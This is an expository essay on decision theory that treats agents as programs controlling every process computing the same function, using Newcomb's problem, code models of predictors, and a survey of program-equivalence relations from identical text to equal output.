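# Program equivalence as the criterion for which processes an agent controls

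## What does it mean to control a process by computing the same function?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires. Most decision theories rank an agent's options by their consequences, so they need an account of which facts an option brings with it. Program equivalence is one such account, from a family of theories that writers on the community blog LessWrong began to publish in 2009. These theories treat an agent as a program and its decision as the program's output. If another process computes the same function, the decision also settles that process's output, wherever it runs and whether or not any signal passes between the two. The *equivalence criterion* is the claim that an agent controls exactly those processes that compute its own function.

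A function is a rule that assigns an output to every input, and many different programs can compute the same function. Two calculators of different makes both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Someone who reads the answer on one knows what the other shows, though neither machine affects the other. Under the equivalence criterion, a decision is like the sum, and the processes that arrive at it are like the calculators. "Control" is a strong word for this link, and the case for using it rests on two puzzles in which agents who rely on the ordinary notion of control end up poorer.

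### Newcomb's problem and the copied prisoner

The physicist William Newcomb devised the first puzzle, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, from *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), a predictor (a process that forecasts the agent's decision and acts on the forecast) sets out two boxes, and the agent may take box B alone or take both. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. The predictor put $1,000,000 in it if it forecast that the agent would take only box B, and left it empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. The predictor has since moved on to its next game, so nothing that happens now can change the contents. The agent has watched a thousand such games, and the forecast was right in every one.

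Causal decision theory, which tells an agent to count only what its act physically causes, recommends taking both boxes. If B is full, taking both yields $1,001,000 and taking B alone yields $1,000,000. If B is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking B alone yields nothing. Taking both is $1,000 better either way, and the act has no influence on whether B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, restate the argument in probabilities. The agent assigns the same probability *p* to B being full whichever act it imagines, so taking both comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of *p*. But agents who reason this way nearly always find B empty. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, agents who take only B can expect $990,000, while those who take both can expect $11,000.

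The second puzzle is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and a copy that reasons in exactly the same way. They sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. With the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the game looks like this:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, copy $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, copy $0 | $1,000 each |

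The causal argument is the same as before. Whichever move the copy makes, the agent gets $1,000 more by defecting. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets $1,000. David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem, with the copy's cooperation in place of the full box.

If both prisoners run the same deterministic program on the same input, the two cells of the payoff matrix in which their choices differ cannot occur. The causal argument still uses those cells when it compares $1,000,000, which the agent can get, with $1,001,000, which no pair of copies ever gets. It leads to two-boxing and defection because it holds the other process fixed while varying the agent's own output.

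One could respond by letting everything that correlates with the act vary along with it. This is roughly what evidential decision theory does: it recommends the act that the agent would be gladdest to learn it had performed. It takes one box and cooperates, but it goes wrong elsewhere. Yudkowsky's example is a gene that makes people fond of chewing gum and also prone to fatal throat abscesses. Among carriers, 89 per cent of those who chew gum die, against 99 per cent of those who do not; among non-carriers the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Chewing protects everybody, yet a person who starts to chew has thereby produced evidence of carrying the gene, and an evidential reasoner may abstain on that account. (Some evidential theorists deny that their theory has this result, by an argument that its proponents think also recommends two boxes in Newcomb's problem.)

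Nozick had challenged one-boxers to name the difference between cases like Newcomb's problem and cases like the gum problem. Yudkowsky begins his answer by noting that a causal reasoner would commit to taking one box if it could do so before the predictor examines it, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill that box. The same reasoner has no motive to commit to avoiding gum. The cases therefore differ in structure even under causal reasoning. Under the equivalence criterion, a possible explanation is that the predictor contains a process that works out the agent's decision, while the gene does not.

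*On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, defends two-boxing as the rational choice in a version with transparent boxes, since it guarantees $1,000 more. The review grants that most people who choose rationally in that game end up with less. On this view, the game pays people for being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such games exist. A game could reward whoever picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would adopt alphabetical order as a theory of choice. They deny that Newcomb's problem is such a game, because the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take, not to how the agent decides. This reply supports looking at functions, since a payoff that depends only on the output is the same for any two programs with the same output. But it doesn't show that the agent's choice determines the prediction, which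 causal decision theorists dispute.

### Programs without a dial

The puzzles become sharper when one writes them as code. Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, imagined a fully deterministic world made of two programs. The agent program, `agent()`, returns a number that stands for an act. The world program, `world()`, returns the agent's payoff. The agent program has access to the source code of both. In Newcomb's problem, let 1 mean "take only B" and 2 mean "take both". Slepnev's model, with its variables renamed, is:

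```
def world():
    box_b = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    box_a = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return box_a + box_b
```

The predictor's forecast is the call in the first line of the body, and the agent's own act is the call in the second.

In an ordinary control problem, the controller sets a variable, and a formula gives how the result depends on it. A few weeks later, *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov 2010) pointed out that this set-up oddly has no such variable. `world()` is a *constant program*, one that takes no input, so its code alone determines its output. The calls to `agent()` don't supply the variable, because `agent()` is a constant program too, and one can paste its code in place of each call. This leaves a longer program with no marked place for a decision.

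A commenter on Nesov's post suggested an easy way round. Replace every call to `agent()` by 1 and run the program, do the same with 2, and pick whichever number pays more. On `world()` this works, with payoffs of 1,000,000 and 1,000. Nesov's reply was to point to his second version:

```
def world2():
    box_b = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    box_a = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return box_a + box_b
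```

Here `agent2()` is the predictor's own program, which returns the same output as `agent()` but might use a different algorithm. An agent that searches the world program for its own name, or for a copy of its own code, finds only one place to substitute and has to treat `agent2()` as an unknown. If `agent2()` returns 1, the substitution gives 1,000,000 for taking one box and 1,001,000 for taking both. If `agent2()` returns 2, it gives 0 and 1,000. Taking both is better by 1,000 in each case, so the agent returns 2, `agent2()` also returns 2, and the payoff is 1,000. This is the causal argument for taking both boxes, and the agent follows it because its search missed one of the two places where its decision matters.

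Nesov's third version makes the mistake more tempting still:

```
def world3(action):
    box_b = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    box_a = 1000 if action == 2 else 0
    return box_a + box_b
```

Now suppose the problem is given as `world3(action)`, and the agent knows that whatever it returns will be passed as `action`. The situation is the same as in `world2()`, but the explicit parameter draws attention to one way the payoff depends on the decision and away from the other, which runs through `agent2()` and determines whether the million is there. Nesov's remedy is to form the constant program that returns `world3(agent())`, which is equivalent to `world2()`. The agent should then ignore where the program was split and work out afresh how the payoff depends on its decision.

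An *instance* of the agent is a part of the world that counts as running the agent program. The *dependence* of the payoff on the decision is the world program with every instance replaced by an open variable. If both calls in `world2()` are instances, the dependence gives 1,000,000 for decision 1 and 1,000 for decision 2. If only the second call is an instance, the dependence is the one a causal decision theorist would use. So the result depends on what counts as an instance. Writing `agent()` twice, as in `world()`, settles that question before the agent starts to reason. An equivalence criterion is a rule for settling it in cases like `world2()`, where the way the program is written leaves it open.

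An agent can control a process whose code does not resemble its own. A comment under Slepnev's post describes a world program that contains `agent1()` and `agent2()`, while the agent knows itself as `agent3()`. If the agent can prove that all three are equivalent, it can decide just as before, even though its own code appears nowhere in the world program.

### Acting on a proof

Nesov argues that an agent can control a constant program even though the program's code already fixes its output, which seems to leave the agent nothing to decide. The output may be fixed, but the agent may be unable to work out what it is. The agent can derive new logical facts from those it knows, but statements about its own action are different. It usually cannot infer whether `agent()==1` is true, but it can make the statement true by returning 1. Anything it has proved to follow from the statement then comes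 true as well, including facts about the payoff.

Slepnev had given a procedure that uses this. The agent program searches through formal proofs, up to some maximum length, for theorems of the form "if `agent()==A` then `world()==U`", for any act *A* and payoff *U*. When the search ends, it returns the *A* from the theorem with the largest *U*. The proofs for `world()` are easy and need no knowledge of how the agent program works, because one can assume that `agent()` is 1, put 1 in both places, and add up.

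For `world2()` there is an extra step. The agent must first prove that `agent2()` returns the same value as `agent()`. Given that lemma, the assumption `agent()==1` yields `agent2()==1`, so box B holds 1,000,000 and the agent takes nothing from box A. The assumption `agent()==2` yields an empty box B and 1,000 from box A. Together the two results say:

> If `agent()==1` then `world2()==1000000`, and if `agent()==2` then `world2()==1000`.

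Nesov calls such a statement a moral argument for returning 1, because the agent's program is written to return 1 once it proves the statement. The agent cannot complete the proof without the lemma. Slepnev said in the discussion of his post that an agent of this type will notice an `agent2()` that *provably* returns the same value as the agent. Such programs are a narrower class than those that return the same value.

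One half of the moral argument has a false premise. The agent returns 1, so "`agent()==2`" is false, and in standard logic a conditional with a false premise is true whatever its second part says. "If `agent()==2` then the payoff is a trillion" is true as well. One might expect the agent to stumble on that theorem and grab both boxes in pursuit of the trillion. Slepnev argues that it cannot. Suppose the search did prove two different payoffs for taking both boxes. The theory could then derive a contradiction from "`agent()==2`", and from a contradiction it could derive any payoff at all, including one above 1,000,000. The agent would act on that theorem and return 2. But then the premise would be true, and the theory would have derived a contradiction from a truth about a simple computation. So if the theory is consistent, and the search has room for the few extra lines of proof, the agent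 finds at most one payoff for each option. (It does not follow that the payoff it finds for a rejected option is the intended one, and valid proofs can supply false ones.)

The agent has a coherent picture of two worlds, only one of which is logically possible, and it cannot tell which until it has chosen. By choosing an action, the agent makes the premise of the corresponding conditional true. Slepnev acknowledged that the scheme is completely impractical for making decisions because it enumerates proofs by brute force. It is useful because it shows that a deterministic program with full access to its own code can weigh alternatives and take account of a predictor that it does not physically affect.

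### From timeless to functional decision theory

Slepnev credited his formalisation to three earlier ideas, each building on the one before: Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, Wei Dai's updateless decision theory and Nesov's "ambient control". Yudkowsky's one-sentence version of his theory, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), is that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it implements, wherever that computation runs or is simulated.

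Yudkowsky's argument starts from a calculator on Mars and a calculator on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. An observer who knows the complete physical starting state of each, but not the product, can learn that the Mars display reads 56,088 and conclude that the Venus display does too. Standard causal diagrams, which draw an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, imply instead that once the starting states are known, any remaining uncertainty about one display should be independent of the uncertainty about the other. Yudkowsky infers that the diagram is missing a variable for the unknown result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display. He adds a similar variable for the result of an agent's decision procedure, and the agent evaluates its options by setting that variable to one value after another. He concedes that he has no full account of how to draw these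 diagrams when one computation is merely correlated with another, or reasons about another without simulating it.

In *Decision theory*, Anna Salamon (2009) compares three variables that an agent might imagine changing: its act, its physical innards, or the output of its algorithm. An agent that varies its act takes both boxes. An agent that varies its innards takes one box, since a predictor that scans its circuitry would have seen different circuitry. But it defects against a distant copy that has never scanned it, because its circuitry has no physical effect on the copy. Only the agent that varies the output of its algorithm, which the copy also runs, both takes one box and cooperates with the copy.

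Wei Dai's proposal, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), uses programs instead of diagrams. Let *S* be the agent's program. If another program calls *S* as a subroutine, the agent's choice of output changes how that program runs, and Dai calls these changes computational consequences. If a program instead calls some *S′* that always gives the same output as *S* on the same input, that program must also run differently, and Dai calls these changes logical consequences. To estimate them, he assumed a "mathematical intuition" subroutine but didn't specify how it worked. Nesov and Slepnev used formal proof in its place, and LessWrong Wiki's *Ambient decision theory* defines the resulting theory by that substitution. In many later treatments, the agent makes a single decision to choose a *policy*, a function from possible observations to actions. The constant programs above allow this, because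 `agent()` can return a policy instead of a single act.

Functional decision theory is the academic statement of the idea, and most of the later literature uses its term, *subjunctive dependence*. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviours subjunctively depend on that function. A coincidental similarity does not create this dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, choosing a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Ordinary causation is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different. An agent that follows the theory asks what would be true if its decision function had a different output.

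This question has an impossible premise, since a deterministic function cannot return anything other than what it does return. Statements about what would follow if it did are *logical counterfactuals*, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of them. Their formal rule therefore takes as given a diagram that shows what depends on what. They say that finding this diagram is perhaps the largest open problem in the theory. In their definition, the dependence comes from computing the same function, but the definition includes no procedure for telling when two systems do so.

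### Two claims in one criterion

Yudkowsky and Soares sum up what their theory requires in a single condition. When an agent imagines choosing differently, it should imagine changes in "all and only those things that subjunctively depend" on the output of its decision procedure. The equivalence criterion has the same two-sided form, and its halves can fail independently:

1. The agent controls every process that computes its own function.
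2. The agent controls nothing else, apart from what follows from those processes.

The second claim needs its qualification even in the simplest cases. The money in box B computes nothing. It is there because a model inside the predictor gave a certain output, just as the scribe's note follows from the display. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the predictor contains an accurate representation of the agent's decision function but does not, as a whole, implement that function. The rest of the predictor acts on the representation's output.

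"The agent's function" means the function of the agent program, which may be a small part of whoever is choosing. Soares, in *notes on can you control the past*, imagines a weaker predictor that cannot predict what a person will draw but can easily predict whether she will take one box. This predictor contains no duplicate of the person, but it may well contain her way of deciding one simple problem. Soares attributes the control to this decision procedure and not to the whole person.

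The causal theorist accepts the second claim but rejects the first, holding that an agent controls only the effects of its own act, which do not include a distant copy. An evidential reasoner who avoids gum because of the gene is taking into account a fact that the second claim excludes. A defender of the criterion has to defend both claims. A counterexample to the first would be a process that computes the agent's function although the agent's choice does not settle its output, perhaps because the two agree only by accident. A counterexample to the second would be a process whose output the choice does settle although it computes some other function. Dai's post contains two candidates for the second kind. Each is a program *S′* that computes a different function from *S* but whose behaviour he still counts as a logical consequence: one returns only the first bit of what *S* returns, and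 the other agrees with *S* on some inputs but not on others.

The two errors also have different costs. An agent that wrongly relies on the first claim may cooperate with a process that would have cooperated anyway, and so give up $1,000 for nothing. An agent that wrongly relies on the second may treat a near-copy as a process it doesn't control, and defect. If the near-copy does the same, each gets $1,000 when both could have had $1,000,000.

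## What can it mean for two programs to be the same?

Whether another process is a copy of the agent, a near-copy or something unrelated depends on which relation between programs the equivalence criterion uses. The candidates range from having identical code to sharing a single output, and they give different results even for simple programs, such as two standard methods of sorting a list of numbers.

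*Insertion sort* takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Given (3, 1, 2), it builds (3), then (1, 3), then (1, 2, 3). *Merge sort* cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the results by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two leading numbers. Given (3, 1, 2), it ends by merging (3) with (1, 2). The two programs return the same list for every input, but the number of comparisons they make can differ greatly. Moschovakis (2000), in *What Is an Algorithm?*, proves that merge sort needs at most *n* log₂ *n* comparisons for *n* numbers. For a list of 1,024 numbers, that is at most 10,240 comparisons, while insertion sort can need 523,776.

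### From identical text to one shared output

The table lists seven relations, from strictest to loosest. Programs that are the same under one relation are also the same under every relation below it. The last column gives programs that are the same under that row's relation but not under the one above it, so all seven relations are different.

| Relation | What it requires | Merge sort and insertion sort | Programs that become the same at this row |
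|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | The same code, character for character | Different | |
| Identical up to renaming | The same code once local variables have matching names | Different | `λx. x` and `λy. y` |
| Convertibility | Rewriting rules lead from one lambda term to the other | Different | `λx. (λy. y) x` and `λx. x` |
| Provable equivalence | A stated theory proves equal output on every input | Same | Merge sort and insertion sort |
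| Equal output on every input | The same function | Same | Two programs that always agree, although the theory cannot prove it |
| Equal output on the inputs that can arise | Agreement on part of the function | Same | A sorting program and one that returns its list unchanged, if every list arrives in order |
| Equal output on the input that does arise | Agreement in one case | Same | A sorting program and one that always returns 1, 2, 3, if the list is 3, 1, 2 |

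Some of these implications have conditions. Identical text guarantees identical behaviour only if the language fixes what each text does. C does not, because it lets the compiler choose the order in which to evaluate parts of an expression. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) exclude such languages from *When are two algorithms the same?* for that reason. Convertible programs are provably equivalent if each rewriting step can be carried out in the theory. Provable equivalence guarantees equal output if the theory is consistent and the programs always halt. If two such programs gave different outputs, a finite computation would show the difference, which would then be provable in the theory and contradict the proof of equivalence.

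Two programs can return the same output on every input even if a given theory cannot prove that they do. Suppose one program always returns 0, and another returns 1 if its input *n* encodes a proof of a contradiction in the theory and 0 otherwise. If the theory is consistent, both programs always return 0. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that these two programs agree.

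Two programs are *extensionally equivalent* if they give the same output on every input. If the programs may run forever, they must also halt on the same inputs. *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving “Couldness”*, a blog post on what it means for a deterministic agent to have options, applies this relation to decision algorithms: two are equivalent if they return the same action for every history of observations.

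*Intensional equivalence* also requires programs to agree in some aspect of how they compute. That aspect can vary, and *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) refers to a "spectrum of intensionality", an idea it traces to Moschovakis. One account of a program's meaning is more intensional than another if it keeps strictly more information about the computation. Provable equivalence is a mixed case because it compares only outputs, but whether a proof exists can depend on how the programs are written.

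### Rewriting one lambda term into another

The lambda calculus is a minimal programming language in which programs are built from functions. A term is a variable, a function `λx. M` that takes an argument `x` and returns `M`, or an application `M N` of a function to an argument. Three rules turn one term into another:

1. Renaming: `λx. M` becomes `λy. M′`, where `M′` is `M` with `y` written for `x`. The name `y` must not already occur in `M`.
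2. Reduction: `(λx. M) N` becomes `M` with `N` written for `x`, after any renaming needed to keep distinct variables distinct.
3. Expansion: a reduction step in reverse.

Two terms are *convertible* if a finite sequence of these steps, applied anywhere inside a term, leads from one to the other. For example, with numbers and addition built in:

```
(λx. x + x) 3           →  3 + 3
(λf. f 3) (λy. y + y)   →  (λy. y + y) 3  →  3 + 3
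```

Both terms reduce to `3 + 3`, so one can reduce the first term to `3 + 3` and then expand that into the second.

Convertibility ignores differences that computation removes, but it still separates some programs that compute the same function. Let `true` be `λa. λb. a`, which returns the first of two arguments, and let `false` be `λa. λb. b`, which returns the second. The programs `λx. x` and `λx. x true false` both return any truth value unchanged, since `true true false` reduces to `true` and `false true false` reduces to `false`. But the two programs are not convertible. By a standard theorem, convertible terms reduce to a common term, and these are different terms that cannot be reduced further.

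The usual programs for merge sort and insertion sort are not convertible either. The proof that they agree on all lists uses induction on the length of the list. Rewriting can unfold a program's definition for an unknown list, but it has no step that corresponds to induction.

### Is there a relation for "the same algorithm"?

Someone who finds extensional equivalence too loose and convertibility too strict may look for a relation in between. Programmers often talk as if there were one. If a class is assigned to program merge sort, the students will write many different programs, but we naturally say they all implemented the same algorithm. Some researchers disagree and count each program as a separate algorithm. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, uses the merge sort example to argue that an algorithm is a set of programs that are "essentially" the same, much as Frege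 took the number 42 to be the set of all sets with 42 members. Two programs are essentially the same, for instance, if they perform two unrelated steps in opposite orders, or if one runs a loop *n* times and the other runs it *n* − 1 times and then performs the step once more outside the loop.

Yanofsky works this out for a small language whose programs build functions on whole numbers from a few basic ones. Joining three of these programs in sequence gives a different text depending on which two are joined first. Treating essentially-the-same programs as identical removes this difference, and the algorithms then form what mathematicians call a category. This is some evidence that his relation is a natural one. He doesn't claim that it is the only one, and calls whether two programs are essentially the same "really a subjective decision". The follow-up paper, *Galois Theory of Algorithms*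 (2010), shows that each set of equivalence relations yields its own structure of algorithms.

Blass and colleagues argue that no equivalence relation captures the ordinary notion of "the same algorithm". They were responding to the logician Richard Shore, who had asked for such a relation but called the problem "probably pie-in-the-sky". They consider only deterministic programs that take small steps and don't interact with anything. This restriction strengthens their case, because a relation that worked for all programs would also work for these.

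Their main example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The modern version divides and keeps the remainder. Dividing 42 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal: 42 becomes 30, 18 and then 6, and 12 becomes 6. The subtracting version is slower, but a child who can't yet divide can follow it. Yet most mathematicians would call both the Euclidean algorithm. The choice of programming language can also prematurely decide whether the two versions are the same. On a simple machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions may become the same program.

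Even one person's answer may change with the purpose. Suppose one program computes *f* and another computes *g*, each in time proportional to the length of its input and with very little memory. One way to compute *f*(*g*(*x*)) is to compute *g*(*x*) first and store it, which is fast but can take a lot of memory. Another is to store nothing and rerun the program for *g* whenever the program for *f* needs another character, which uses little memory but can take time that grows with the square of the length. These are different algorithms if memory is tight, but the difference is an implementation detail if neither time nor memory matters. Even renaming variables can matter. Blass and colleagues imagine a program whose variable names are each as long as *War and Peace*, which would crash a real compiler.

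A decision theorist could answer these two points by fixing the purpose: the relation should pick out the processes whose outputs the agent's choice settles. That doesn't help with their third argument, which connects merge sort to insertion sort by small steps. It comes from the way Blass alphabetises exam papers. He divides the pile into small stacks, sorts each stack by insertion, and merges the stacks in pairs until one is left. The size of the stacks is a matter of convenience. With stacks of one paper, the method is merge sort. With a single stack that holds the whole pile, it is insertion sort. Someone might reasonably say that a slight change in stack size never changes the algorithm, and still deny that merge sort and insertion sort are the same. But an equivalence relation must be transitive: if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. (The chain is finite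 only for a fixed number of papers. For piles of any size, one sequence of methods starts at merge sort and another starts at insertion sort, and neither reaches the other end.)

This is a serious problem for a criterion of control, because control of this kind should be transitive. If an agent's choice settles the output of one program, and that output settles the output of another, then the choice settles both. A relation that follows ordinary judgements about algorithms would link each program to its neighbours in the chain but not the two ends to each other. Extensional equivalence avoids the problem, since every program in the chain computes the same function. A stricter relation has to divide the chain somewhere, and the choice of where may look arbitrary.

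Moschovakis draws it by identifying an algorithm with a system of equations. Merge sort is the system that contains

```
sort(u) = u                                            if u has at most one item
sort(u) = merge(sort(first_half(u)), sort(second_half(u)))       otherwise
```

together with equations for `merge`. A machine that runs merge sort must also settle which half to sort first, or whether to sort both at once. The equations leave this open, and the bound on the number of comparisons follows from them alone. On this view the machines are implementations of the algorithm. (In Blass and Gurevich, in *Algorithms vs. Machines*, the reply is that a suitably abstract kind of machine can describe merge sort at its natural level after all.)

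Moschovakis (2021), in *Elementary recursive algorithms*, turns this idea into an exact relation. One first puts each program into a canonical form by moving nested expressions into their own equations. Two programs then express the same algorithm, roughly, if their canonical forms differ only in the names of variables and the order of the equations. He proves that this relation is decidable, unlike extensional equivalence. Under it, merge sort and insertion sort are different algorithms, and so are the two versions of Euclid's method, since one uses division as a basic operation and the other uses subtraction. Programs for sorting exams would also differ if they had different stack sizes written into their code. Because the relation depends closely on a program's text, it would separate many programs that people ordinarily count as the same.

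Others have kept looking for a better criterion. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces. Under this definition, two differently written programs that return a truth value unchanged express the same algorithm. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) uses the name "Milner's algorithmic equivalence hypothesis" for the claim that a correct equivalence relation exists. For a simple class of programs, it proposes one candidate relation and a coarser relation as an outer limit, so no candidate may equate programs that the coarser relation distinguishes.

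*A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2025) defines a distance between programs instead of a yes-or-no test of sameness. It considers transformations that turn any program into one that computes the same function, such as deleting comments. The complexity of a transformation is the length of its shortest description. A chain of transformations can lead from one program to another, and the distance between the two programs is the complexity of the most complex transformation in the chain, using the chain that makes this as low as possible. For every function, some programs that compute it are arbitrarily far apart.

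Only the hardest step counts, so a long chain of easy steps covers no more distance than its hardest step. This removes the puzzle about the exam papers, but does so by putting the two sorting methods close together. A special-purpose transformation can also swap one fixed program for another and leave everything else unchanged, and its description needs to be only slightly longer than the two programs combined. Merge sort and insertion sort are both short, so the distance between them is small. The metric is therefore a poor measure of how differently two short programs work. It is better at separating programs whose equivalence takes a lot of information to certify.

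### Which relation do decision theorists have in mind?

Decision theorists seldom state exactly which equivalence relation they mean, but their wording and examples narrow it down. Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence in terms of computing the same function, which is extensional equivalence. Yudkowsky's earlier phrase, "abstract computation", and Salamon's "algorithm" could also describe a stricter relation. Their examples use exact copies, which are the same under every relation in the table, so they don't settle which relation is meant.

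Dai's standard case is a program that always gives the same output on the same input, but his formal rule in *Towards a New Decision Theory* requires less. When the agent receives an input *X*, it considers each possible output *Y* and estimates how the programs it cares about would run if it returned *Y*. It supposes only its output on *X*, so a program that agrees with the agent on *X* and differs elsewhere can still vary with the choice. This is closest to equal output on the input that arises, although Dai leaves the actual links between programs to the agent's "mathematical intuition".

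Slepnev's agent uses provable equivalence, with a limit on the length of the proof. In his original post, Nesov required only that `agent2()` be "known to compute the same output" as `agent()`. He later specified convertibility of lambda terms, which he likened to what type theorists call judgemental equality. Two terms are judgementally equal when rules of computation turn one into the other. The alternative is propositional equality, which holds when there is a proof that the two are equal. Nesov doubted that this would be an improvement, because propositional equality can link even more programs and he thought judgemental equality already linked too many.

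*Naturalized induction*, a blog post on how an agent could find itself in a model of the physical world, uses the sorting example against the proposal that a process implements a program to the extent that their outputs correlate. It objects that merge sort and insertion sort always have the same output but very different "subjective experiences". This difference may matter to an agent that wants to know which process it is, but it matters less to one that wants to know what its choice determines. A game from the same post illustrates this. Two similar agents sit in separate rooms, each with a button. If agent 1 presses its button, the world gains 1 unit of value, and if agent 2 presses, the world loses 50.

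Suppose the two agents compute the same function by different methods, as the two sorting programs do, and both receive the same input. Agent 1 knows which one it is. If it uses extensional equivalence, it expects that both will press or neither will, so it doesn't press. If it uses convertibility, it treats agent 2's decision as fixed and presses to gain the extra unit. Agent 2 computes the same function, so it presses too, and the result is a loss of 49. The difference in method doesn't prevent this loss because it never affects the output, which is a reason to prefer extensional equivalence here.

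### What is left to compare in a constant program

In Slepnev's and Nesov's models, however, most of the table collapses. Their `agent()` takes no input, so there is no difference between agreeing on every input and agreeing in the one case that arises. Extensional equivalence of constant programs is just having the same output. Provable equivalence comes to the same thing for programs that halt, because a theory that can check computations can prove what such a program returns by going through its steps. (The proof may be longer than the agent's search allows.)

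For constant programs, convertibility also amounts to having the same output, although it looked like an intensional relation. If two constant programs both reduce to 1, one can reduce the first to 1 and then expand 1 into the second. Merge sort and insertion sort are not convertible, but merge sort applied to 3, 1, 2 is convertible with insertion sort applied to 3, 1, 2, since both reduce to the list 1, 2, 3. Under Nesov's relation, an agent that deliberates and returns 1 is therefore equivalent to a program whose entire code is `return 1`, so the criterion can easily count too much as control. Of the seven relations, only identical text and identity up to renaming still depend on more than the output.

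Treating a whole policy as the decision brings back some of the detail. A commenter on Nesov's post raised a prisoner's dilemma in which the two players' payoffs differ slightly, and suggested that the world program pass each player's number to `agent()`. Nesov replied that the agent could instead return a program with parameters, in this case a rule that gives a move for each player number. With two player numbers and two moves, there are four such rules. The rule "always cooperate" returns the same move for player 1 as the rule "cooperate only as player 1", but they are different decisions. Chance agreement also becomes rarer. A random choice between two moves matches the agent's half the time, while a random rule for ten observations with two moves each matches the agent's once in 1,024.

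Policies can also restore some information about method, depending on how they are compared. If `agent()` returns merge sort as its policy and `agent2()` returns insertion sort, the two decisions are the same function but different programs, and they are not convertible. But if there are only finitely many observations and the policy is a plain table of moves, the table doesn't record how the moves are computed. Neither comparison preserves how the agent arrived at its policy. For example, a program that evaluates a thousand policies and then returns merge sort is still convertible with one that immediately returns a hard-coded merge sort.

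## Why can equal output link an agent to things it does not control?

An agent that returns 1 is equivalent to the constant program `return 1`, and a piece of paper with a "1" on it can stand in for that program. Under the equivalence criterion, the agent then controls the number on the paper, even if someone wrote it years ago and had never heard of the agent. Nesov raises this as an objection to his own approach in *If you're in a situation, then it must be possible?*, a comment thread on LessWrong. He considers an agent that answers "No" to some question. Every other "No" in the world, whatever produced it, has the same value as the agent's answer, so the agent controls all of them. To work out what would follow from answering "Yes", it would have to imagine a world in which all those answers are also "Yes".

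This is a *spurious dependence*, a link that the criterion counts as control although the agent's choice does not determine the fact. Yudkowsky and Soares meant to exclude such links when they wrote that mere statistical correlation does not entail subjunctive dependence, but their definition requires only that two systems compute the same function. Objecting that a piece of paper computes nothing doesn't help much, because a simple device that displays 1 whenever someone switches it on does compute something, and the agent doesn't control the device either.

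### Removing the agent from the world

The thread belongs to the post *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, which discusses a puzzle known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is stuck in the desert, and a driver who predicts perfectly will take him to town only if he will pay once he gets there. In the post's version, the traveller loses 1,000,000 if he stays in the desert and 50 if he pays. Most people on LessWrong agree that he should pay, but it is surprisingly hard to say what happens if he doesn't. A traveller who never pays cannot be in town, because the driver would have left him behind. Asking what he would do in town therefore means reasoning from a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from that. The situation becomes possible if the driver makes a mistake once in 10,000 trips, but a traveller may want to treat a driver who sometimes errs differently from one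 who never does.

Nesov avoids the contradiction by splitting the agent's reasoning into two phases. Here is the puzzle as a world program, with `agent2()` as the driver's prediction:

```
def desert():
    if agent2() == "pay":
        return -50 if agent() == "pay" else 0
    return -1000000
```

In the first phase, the agent looks for its own instances in the world program and removes them, which leaves gaps. The program with gaps is the dependence:

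```
def dependence(d):
    if d == "pay":
        return -50 if d == "pay" else 0
    return -1000000
```

In the second phase, the agent fills the gaps with each option in turn. "Pay" gives −50 and "refuse" gives −1,000,000, so the agent pays. Neither option gives 0, the payoff for a free ride. Trying "refuse" creates no contradiction, because the program no longer contains an agent whose code would return something else.

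On this approach, the agent treats a perfect predictor as another instance of itself. The first phase, in which the agent looks for its instances, is the hard part. Nesov stresses that the agent does this before it knows its decision and without trying out possible decisions. He also notes that the dependence should yield a program equivalent to the original world program when the agent is put back into the gaps, though the program's text may differ.

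### A paper that matches by chance

A small game illustrates the problem that the piece of paper causes in the first phase. The agent gets 10 for choosing 1. It also gets 1,000 if the paper reads 2, whichever number the agent chooses. The person who wrote on the paper knew nothing about the agent.

```
def paper_world():
    bonus = 1000 if paper() == 2 else 0
    wage = 10 if agent() == 1 else 0
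    return bonus + wage
```

Choosing 1 is better by 10 whatever the paper reads. Suppose the paper reads 2 and the agent counts it as an instance of itself. The agent then removes both `paper()` and `agent()`, and the resulting dependence gives 10 for choice 1 and 1,000 for choice 2. So the agent chooses 2 and receives 1,000, when it could have had 1,010 by choosing 1. The outcome doesn't reveal the mistake, because the paper and the agent both gave 2 and the criterion requires only equal output.

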